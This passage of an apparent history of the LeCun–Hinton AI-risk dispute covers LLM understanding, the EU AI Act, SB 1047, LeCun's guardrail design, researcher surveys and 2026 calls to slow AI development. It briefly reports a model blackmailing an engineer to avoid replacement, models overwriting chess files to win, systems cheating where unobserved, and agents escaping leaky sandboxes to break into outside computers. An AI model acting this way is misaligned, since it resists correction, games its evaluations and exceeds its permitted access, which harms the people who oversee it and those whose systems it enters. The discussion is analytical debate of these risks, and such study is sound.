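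LeCun added that an LLM uses the same amount of computation for every token, so it can't use more per token for a harder question. But he also said that the total computation grows with the length of the answer. A model can therefore get around the limit by writing out its working. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do this at length before answering, and reported that its accuracy in mathematics rose when it worked for longer. If errors accumulated as simply as the formula assumes, the longer working should have made its answers worse.

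### What understanding implies about extinction risk

None of this settles whether AI could kill everyone. A commenter on Marcus's post wrote that AGI is dangerous whether or not GPT-4 understands anything, just as a hydrogen bomb is dangerous even though a nuclear reactor can't explode in the same way. The commenter also expected people to say that the first AGI "doesn't really understand anything".

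LeCun's own 2019 example of a virus, which kills people without any intelligence, shows that a machine's lack of understanding wouldn't make it safe. He even treated shallow understanding as a danger. In a May 2024 Financial Times interview, summarised on Slashdot, he again called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they can answer accurately only if they have had the right training data.

Understanding doesn't imply danger either. A doctor understands poisons and doesn't poison patients. The worried researchers' argument for extinction also required the machine to have harmful goals, or to cause harm in pursuit of harmless ones, and to have enough power that people couldn't stop it. Russell's coffee robot has a motive to cause harm because of its harmless goal, and understanding would only help it act on that motive.

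The participants held nearly every combination of views on understanding and extinction risk. Hinton thought that LLMs understand and that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng agreed about understanding but rejected the danger. LeCun denied both deep understanding and the danger. Marcus agreed with LeCun about understanding but thought LeCun had no plausible argument about risk, "just a hope" that everything would turn out all right.

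Whether LLMs understand the world matters more to when AI might become dangerous than to whether it could. Larger versions might become dangerous within years if LLMs already have a rough model of the world, but if LeCun was right that they lack essential parts, researchers first have to invent those parts, which might take decades. This would explain why Hinton, who had recently shortened his estimates, cared so much about the question. But LeCun wanted to build machines that understand the world and plan their actions, and if he succeeded, he would lose his best reason for thinking the danger was distant.

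### Products, research and the EU AI Act

The week's other argument was about the European Union's AI Act, which was in its final negotiations. The European Parliament wanted the law to cover foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly rejected this in November. According to *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), they wanted the developers of these models to regulate themselves and the law to apply to risky applications. The law would then have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

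This was very close to LeCun's rule from April that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. That autumn he recommended an essay by his colleague Julian Togelius, who argued that regulating AI research would require governments to police people's use of their own computers to an unacceptable degree.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI, defended the same rule on 16 November in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He compared foundation models to the programming language C. Criminals can write malicious software in C, but governments ban the malicious software, not the language. The comparison fits weak models fairly well, but it fits less well as models improve, because writing malicious software in C takes skill and a capable model can write it for someone who lacks that skill.

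Tegmark's side doubted that anyone could separate the model from the product. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, noted in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. On that view, GPT-4 is also a product, and LeCun's rule would allow governments to regulate it. In April, LeCun had himself described OpenAI's releases as product development.

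LeCun's rule also has a problem if the danger is loss of control. A product rule applies when a company starts selling something, but a system could escape or deceive its developers while they are still testing it. Even the industries LeCun cited as models regulate some research. Drug companies need permission to test a new medicine on people, and biologists who work with dangerous germs must follow laboratory safety rules. LeCun could answer that AI research in 2023 was nowhere near that dangerous, but that argument depends on the size of the risk and wouldn't justify exempting research in general.

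Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the argument on X on 26 November. By then he was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and led its lobbying. He and LeCun had published an opinion piece, with more than 150 other signatories, warning that over-regulation of generative AI would kill innovation. O wrote on LinkedIn that the proposed rules could be the "final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty", as quoted in The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*.

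Tegmark told O that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik*, called the dispute "extremely salty, fun and also substantive". By his account, Tegmark said that O was being hypocritical, because he had favoured aggressive AI regulation as a minister, and that his conduct looked like corruption. Mowshowitz thought that O and LeCun were, if anything, less kind to Tegmark. O's new job was a good reason to check his claims carefully, but he could still be right that a badly written law would hurt European start-ups.

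Hinton, Bengio and Marcus made a more useful case in two open letters. They argued that only the developers of a foundation model know its training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses. If the law covered only applications, a small European company that built a product on somebody else's model would be responsible for faults it could not see or repair. They estimated that rules for the models themselves would affect fewer than 20 organisations, each with more than $100 million in capital. This answers O's concern about start-ups in general, but not about Mistral, which hoped to become one of those organisations.

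Marcus thought that LeCun won on understanding, because Hinton had "just an intuition", and that Tegmark was the only clear winner overall, because almost everything he said about regulation was true. Marcus was not a neutral judge, since on both issues he picked the person who already shared his view. He had doubted for years that neural networks understand language, and he had signed letters in favour of the rules Tegmark wanted.

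The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). All general-purpose models would have to meet minimum standards, mostly on transparency and copyright. Stricter rules would apply by default to models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The article called the minimum standards far too weak and said that only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models were above the threshold. LeCun therefore lost on the principle that the law should leave models alone, although the compromise spared nearly all existing models from the stricter rules.

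LeCun complained afterwards that the rules on foundation models had been "added late in the text" by negotiators. In *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* (2023), Marcus replied that the French government had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. That makes LeCun's description misleading, though it doesn't show that he was lying. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no such rules, and the Parliament added its own version only in 2023, so LeCun may have been thinking of the Parliament's version.

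### California's SB 1047

The same argument moved to California in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms. The bill defined these to include attacks with mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

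LeCun and Ng campaigned against the bill on X and elsewhere. LeCun wrote that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop them from developing it, and would certainly stop companies from releasing open models. He also said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few delusional think-tanks. Ng argued that safety is a property of applications and not of technologies. He said an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that a law holding motor makers responsible for the bombs would drive them out of business.

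Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a public letter in August, calling it remarkably light-touch for the size of the risk. Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, although his company, xAI, was training very large models. Anthropic wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture the previous autumn, since OpenAI and Google were two of the three companies he had accused of seeking regulation.

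The researchers were no more polite than before, but their arguments had become more specific. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, worried that the shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models, because the original developer might switch them off. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. This addressed her concern, but it also meant nobody could shut down a dangerous open model once people had downloaded it.

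Wiener changed other clauses in response to critics. He dropped provisions that would have created a state agency for advanced AI and made it perjury to lie to that agency about safety. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard that American courts already apply in negligence cases. Anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining an open model, and used enough computing power, would become responsible for the new version in place of the original developer. The bill also excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which addressed the sceptics' argument that terrorists can already look up instructions.

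The clause on retraining came closest to meeting Ng's objection about motors, but it left Meta with a problem. People had removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for far less than $10 million, and under the bill Meta would still have had to take reasonable care against that. If no safeguard could survive such cheap changes, a cautious company might decide not to release the model. LeCun saw this as the end of open AI. The bill's supporters could answer that a company should keep a model to itself if anyone could cheaply turn it into a weapon. Both sides understood the clause in much the same way, but they disagreed about how likely it was that a model would be that dangerous.

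The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it didn't take into account whether a system was used in a risky setting, which is close to LeCun's rule about products. But Newsom didn't share LeCun's reason for opposing the bill, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

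### LeCun and Hinton after the veto

On 8 October 2024, Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made modern neural networks possible. In his first interviews afterward, he warned that people have no experience of living with things more intelligent than themselves, and that such systems might get out of control.

Three days later, the Wall Street Journal published an interview in which LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." He still compared AI unfavourably to a cat. TechRadar's *Meta's AI chief is right to call AI fearmongering 'BS'* agreed that AI would not plot to murder everyone, but argued that people might rely on it too much, for example by letting it act on a false warning of a missile attack. That risk is greater if LeCun is right that AI understands little.

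The remark about cats described the AI of 2024, while Hinton was warning about machines that did not yet exist. LeCun had discussed those machines at length with Russell, Griffiths and Fridman. Each time he gave reasons to think that people could control them, but readers who saw only "complete B.S." did not see those reasons.

Hinton repeated his warning in his Nobel banquet speech in December. He said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first. Later that month he told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. The figure expressed how worried he was more than it measured the risk, since he didn't derive it from a model or data. But it was more specific than his view in the spring of 2023, when he had said only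 that extinction was "not inconceivable".

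## 2025 and 2026: the dispute as AI advanced

In 2023 LeCun had accepted that Hassabis, at least, was sincere about the danger. He was less generous to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. By early June 2025, a Threads user had asked him whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. LeCun replied that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'".

### LeCun's attacks on Amodei

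According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun said Amodei either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to have AI. He also called Amodei deluded about how powerful and dangerous current systems were.

This leaves out a third explanation, which is that someone who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway may think it safer for cautious people to build it first. That reasoning may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for whoever holds it, but it isn't dishonest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something close to it in posts quoted by IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes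 well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He added that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and that executives expressed it more openly in private than in the press.

Coxon was attacking his former employers, so he had little reason to defend their honesty. That makes his account decent evidence that the fear is sincere. It doesn't clear Amodei of the moral charge, and if anything strengthens it, because a person who sincerely thinks a technology might kill everyone has more to justify when he builds it.

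In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for a large espionage campaign, with almost no human oversight. The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few intrusions reached sensitive systems. US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, he added that these people were using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

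Security specialists complained more specifically about missing evidence. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, pointed out that Anthropic had not published a single indicator of compromise, such as a malicious address or file, that other defenders could look for on their own machines. Without these indicators, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much Claude had done alone. LeCun also reposted an analysis in which somebody had asked Claude to assess the paper. This was a poor test because Claude could identify missing evidence in the text but could not verify whether the attack had happened.

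LeCun's explanation of Anthropic's motive doesn't fit the case very well. The spies had used Claude, a closed model, so Anthropic was publicizing the misuse of its own product. LeCun could answer that strict rules for everybody would still hurt open developers most. But because the spies were working through Anthropic's service, the company had a chance to notice them and shut them out, which nobody could have done if they had downloaded an open model.

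### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton and LeCun had a friendlier exchange that August. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August, Hinton said that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control". This is instrumental convergence, which Russell and LeCun had argued about in 2019. By 2025 there was some experimental evidence to cite. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, mentions models that cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. In another test, a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Researchers had set up these situations, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

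Hinton did not think people could keep such systems submissive. According to eWeek's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, he argued that the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any attempt to subdue them. He suggested that developers instead give AI "maternal instincts", because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

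Hinton also expected most of these AI mothers to keep the instinct, "because they don't want us to die". Instrumental convergence would help people here, because a system that wants them to live has a reason to preserve that want, since a later version without it might let them die. But a system with a slightly wrong instinct would have the same reason to resist correction. He also said only that "most" would keep the instinct, and one superintelligent system that dropped it might be enough to cause a disaster.

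The proposal also treats the two parts of extinction risk differently. If Hinton's plan worked, AI would not kill everyone, but people might still permanently lose control over their future, much as a baby can influence its mother but doesn't choose where the family lives. He seemed prepared to accept this, saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun was referring to a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he had defended against Yudkowsky in April 2023 and on stage in Toronto.

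### How LeCun's design is meant to work

LeCun described most of the machinery to James Manyika, a senior Google executive, in a conversation published in the journal *Dædalus* (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*), and the guardrails in his LinkedIn post. Put together, the system would work like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the sensors pick up into an abstract description of the situation and drops details that nobody could predict. LeCun's comparison is the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule.
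2. A world model takes that description and an action the system is considering, and predicts what the situation will be afterwards. By repeating this step, the system can predict the result of a whole series of actions.
3. A person sets the objective by specifying the situation they want.
4. The system searches for a series of actions whose predicted result meets the objective.
5. Guardrails, which the designers have fixed in advance, rule out some of these plans. The most important are submission to humans and empathy. Others are simple, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.
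6. The system acts, compares the result with its prediction and corrects the world model if it was wrong.

Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a knife when somebody asks it to pass the salt. It can do this in two seconds by swinging its arm past a guest, or in six by putting the knife down first. The robot will swing its arm if speed is its only objective, but will put the knife down first if it has the guardrail.

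The guardrail's effect depends on how strict it is. If the designers write it as a three-second penalty, the dangerous plan counts as taking five seconds, which is still less than the safe plan's six. If they write it as an absolute rule, no amount of saved time can outweigh it. LeCun's phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a rule. But almost any movement near people carries some chance of hitting one of them, and a robot that tolerated no risk would never move, so somebody still has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

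LeCun's design has an advantage over current LLMs. Developers make an LLM safer partly by training it on examples of good answers, but as LeCun had told Fridman, those examples can't cover every question. In his design, the guardrails apply to each plan as the system considers it, even in situations nobody anticipated during training.

Researchers have tested part of this. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) reproduces the summary of a paper on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model trained on less than 62 hours of video of robots. Robot arms in two laboratories used the model to pick up objects and put them down, given only a picture of the goal. The researchers had collected no data from those arms in those rooms. This is good evidence for planning with a world model on simple tasks, but it doesn't test guardrails, because getting past them wouldn't help a robot move a cup.

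LeCun was right that his idea and Hinton's have a lot in common. Both want to build motives into AI, and both compare these motives to the instincts evolution gave animals. But they disagree about who should be in charge. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton said people should stop thinking of themselves as the boss. LeCun told Manyika that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". He compared the systems to PhD students, though he noted that a student is supposed to become independent eventually.

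LeCun has an answer to Hinton's worry that clever machines will escape control. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of how the machine chooses its actions, so it has no separate goal that would lead it to get past them. A machine that really has submission among its objectives would not look for a way to stop submitting. This is a good answer as long as the guardrails correctly express what their designers intended.

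### Writing the objectives

Most of the worried researchers think the design fails at that condition. To follow even a simple rule like "Don't run people over", the machine has to recognise a person in the abstract description that its encoder produces. The encoder learned that description from data, and no engineer wrote down which part of it stands for a person. Empathy is much harder because nobody has a formula for it. Designers would probably have to train another network to score plans for empathy, and that network would make mistakes.

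Searching makes those mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the network approves only one harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. If some of them meet the objective faster than any harmless plan, the planner will choose one of them. Bengio had raised a version of this problem in 2019, when LeCun suggested letting AI systems judge each other.

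There are also harms that nobody lists. For example, a delivery robot can avoid running anyone over and still block an ambulance. Even with "submission to humans," the designers would have to decide which humans the machine should obey, and what it should do when two of them give opposite orders or one asks it to hurt the other.

In 2019 LeCun said that designers would add new terms to the list as bad behaviour turned up, and he still expects them to have time to do this. He has never claimed that they will get the list right first time. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. His remarks appear in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에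 반박* (박, 2026).

This reply is reasonable for most guardrails. If a robot blocks an ambulance, its makers can then add a rule about ambulances. The reply is much weaker for the guardrail about submission, because a system that has stopped submitting may not let anyone add a rule.

LeCun's own comparison with instincts also gives some reason for concern. He pointed out on LinkedIn that people's urge to care for their children extends to helpless animals, even ones they might otherwise eat, and he meant this as a hopeful sign. But natural selection favoured care for children, and the resulting drive also covers kittens but mostly not pigs. Someone who knew only what the instinct was for could hardly have predicted that. People who hope a machine will look after them would want to know in advance whether its care would extend to them.

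### Yudkowsky's book and the October statement

Yudkowsky thinks designers have no chance of getting this right with present methods. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI will go beyond human level, that the goals developers train into a system will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect a neural network's plans because they grow the network instead of designing it. The last point is also an argument for LeCun's approach, since he wants engineers to set objectives explicitly.

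A reviewer for Lawfare thought the book was persuasively written but didn't prove its main thesis. The reviewer said it left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. LeCun and Yudkowsky had disagreed about all three on Twitter in the spring of 2023.

On 22 October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and it had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's next newsletter.

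The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have lasted six months. This ban would last until scientists agreed, which could take a long time, as the dispute between the three Turing laureates shows. One dissenter on either side can't prevent a broad consensus, but the field was split far more evenly than that. The statement is still closer to LeCun's position than it looks. He had said in 2023 that if people couldn't make such a machine safe, they would not build it. Unlike the signatories, who wanted a law to enforce this, he trusted companies to do it voluntarily.

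### The calls to slow down in 2026

After leaving Meta at the end of 2025, LeCun became executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds world models and is named after "advanced machine intelligence", the term he prefers to AGI. He remained critical of LLMs. In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He said people mistook the ability to manipulate language for intelligence. At a conference in July, he said he had left Meta to build world models and considered LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

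In May, LeCun had advised people to ignore the chief executives of AI companies because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). That is fair, but he now had a vested interest too, because his company would do better if investors believed that LLMs were nearing their limits.

LeCun did defend a competitor in June, when the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos 5. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said in Paris, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He seems simply to believe that people should have access to AI. Neither his business nor his feelings about Amodei easily explain his objection, because the models were closed and came from a company he had been attacking for a year.

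By then, people inside the AI laboratories were calling for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help them build a slowdown plan (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei then published an essay arguing that the pace had to change. Altman endorsed it, as did Musk, who wrote, "Dario is right."

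Hinton told BBC Newsnight on 10 September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". In December 2024 he had said 10% to 20% within 30 years. A 10% risk in each of three decades would come to about 27% over 30 years, which is higher than his earlier estimate. The difference is weak evidence that he had raised his estimate, because the interviewer had suggested the 10% and Hinton said in the same conversation that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

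Bengio wrote the next day that AI systems already had the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese round-up of the warnings, also gives Bengio's view that companies may be hiding misalignment instead of fixing it, because their methods reward systems that cheat without getting caught. In a November interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compared such systems to drivers who learn where the speed detectors are and slow down only there. He said he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before the summer. He wanted companies to stop developing more capable systems, and his own non-profit, LawZero, was looking for a way to train AI without teaching it to cheat.

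LeCun told Fortune that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called Amodei "completely deluded" and, later in the interview, "crazy". In Seoul he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. He offered no new argument to Hinton or Bengio in either place, and mostly targeted the executives.

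His account of those executives had become hard to follow. He told Fortune that their warnings were bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He had a point. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* noted that AI share prices fell after the calls for a slowdown, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But if the warnings cost the companies money, greed is a poor explanation for them. On 22 November he offered a different explanation, writing on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" so that open models would become illegal "and *he* would stay in control". He said Amodei had been doing this ever since GPT-2, the 2019 model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse.

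Amodei had denied this in July, saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thought people could misuse more powerful ones for cyberattacks and biological attacks. LeCun's post also repeated his 2023 comparison with the Ottoman Empire's resistance to printing. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* notes that historians doubt some accounts of the Ottoman bans, and that printers in Aleppo were already using Arabic script in 1706.

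### Three claims from 2023 and what happened to them

The claim that LLMs would stay poor at planning has held up badly. METR, which tests AI agents, measures the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, the model named in the pause letter, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, more than 250 times as long, after three years of progress. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A model can't do two days of a programmer's work without some sort of plan. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors is consistent with this result only if error rates fell enormously or the models learned to correct themselves.

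LeCun could say that he wasn't talking about these systems. He told Manyika that a "pure" LLM does no searching, and that models which generate many answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He called that method a very primitive form of the search he has in mind. Developers have added a lot to LLMs since 2023, but that year he bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years. With less than two years left, the leading laboratories were still building on them.

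METR's figures don't settle whether LLMs can plan in general. Its tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check the result, and succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. No one has shown that an LLM can plan how to move around a kitchen. In Seoul, LeCun made an exception for mathematics and programming, but said that in other fields AI still mostly reproduced what people already knew. Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini models, is much more impressed by LLMs than LeCun is. But he said in May that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

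**Designers would simply build systems not to misbehave.** In 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the designers, describing their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) as "leaky and horribly designed". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Fortune. 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, also blamed weak containment rather than any drive towards autonomy.

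If they are right, LeCun's explanation clears the agents of blame but undermines his own optimism, which depends on designers being competent. Since 2016 he had argued that a disaster would require stupid engineering mistakes, which competent designers would not make. He was now saying that some of the richest and most experienced AI companies in the world had made them. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what it was asked to do, and that is why it is dangerous.

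The incidents partly matched LeCun's prediction, since the failures were limited, people noticed them, and OpenAI paused parts of its development in response. They don't show that AI will escape permanently or kill anyone. They also don't test LeCun's guardrails, because they involved LLM agents, which he had never claimed were safe by design. His original question with Yudkowsky was whether a much more capable system would also fail on a small scale first, which no number of small failures can answer.

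Closed laboratories have kept a lead over open models, but a short one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, found that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests and that the gap had narrowed, according to NDTV. A leaked Google memo had raised the concern in 2023 that closed laboratories could not stay ahead, and LeCun still makes a more general argument against secrecy. He told Manyika that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down", and that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas. He was right if he meant that no company could get too far ahead to be caught, but wrong if he meant that the lead would disappear.

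A one-year gap between models matters more when AI is improving quickly. Based on METR's figures, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled roughly every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. At that rate, a model one year behind could handle tasks only about a sixth as long. The comparison is rough because the gap in the safety report comes from other tests, but it suggests that "less than a year" can still be a large difference in what a model can do.

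The figure doesn't show whether secrecy slows research, since nobody knows how fast the closed laboratories would have moved if they had published everything. It doesn't settle the safety argument either. LeCun can take a short lag as proof that restricting open models is futile as well as harmful. For Bengio, it means that anyone may be able to download a model as capable as today's closed ones within a year.

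## How other AI researchers received the exchanges

In the autumn of 2023, a user on X complained that it was hard to make the public care about AI risk. LeCun replied that people in North America and the EU were already scared enough, and he argued against the whole debate by citing "the opinion of the *vast* majority of AI scientists and engineers (me included)". He made much the same assumption when he appealed to the "silent majority" that October. In November, Hinton pointed instead to the "many other equally qualified experts" who took the danger seriously. A large field can contain many such experts even if most researchers disagree with them, so testing LeCun's claim requires counting how many researchers hold each view.

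### The survey of October 2023

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, was doing such a count that same month. It emailed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. It asked some of them to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

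*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and four of the ten put the risk at 10% or more. From these same ten answers, LeCun could say that the typical researcher thinks humanity will very probably be fine, and Hinton could say that four in ten see a risk nobody would accept on a flight.

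AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction risk using four versions of the question, and gave each participant two of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that on every version, a majority answered at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% answered at least 10%. LeCun had put his own estimate below 1% in a 2023 post cited by Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most respondents therefore gave a figure at least five times his, and he was wrong about their views.

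LeCun's best defence is that most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply. If 15% replied and half of those put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only 7.5% of the people contacted. The other 92.5% could all have agreed with LeCun, but only if everyone who ignored the email put the risk under 5%, which is hard to believe. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, about 29% of everyone contacted would put the risk that high. LeCun would then have a majority, though not a vast one. He had also mentioned engineers, and AI Impacts contacted only people who publish.

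The survey also drew other criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out the half of the question about disempowerment. Some social scientists objected to asking for a probability at all, because doing so treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also pointed out that the group running the survey focuses on existential risk. These are good reasons not to use 5% as a forecast, but they matter less for testing LeCun's claim, which was about what researchers believe, not whether they are right. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate her methods, and admitted that her blog post on the 2022 round had been terse.

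AI Impacts ran the 2022 round in the summer, months before ChatGPT and before the public quarrel. A majority already gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so Hinton's resignation and the open letters of 2023 can't have caused that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that machine-learning researchers in late 2019 were markedly optimistic about what human-level AI would do for society, which is compatible with allowing a 5% chance of a terrible outcome.

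### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

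The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the answers changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents already said at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In December 2024, 51% did across three versions. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, which a change in who replied could easily produce.

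Still, half of the respondents now put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, which is far from a vast majority dismissing the idea. But most did not favor slowing down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who saw a risk of 10% or more did not choose a slower pace. Some may have thought that safety research would progress along with everything else, or that a slowdown would hand the lead to somebody worse. Most respondents (72%) wanted more safety research.

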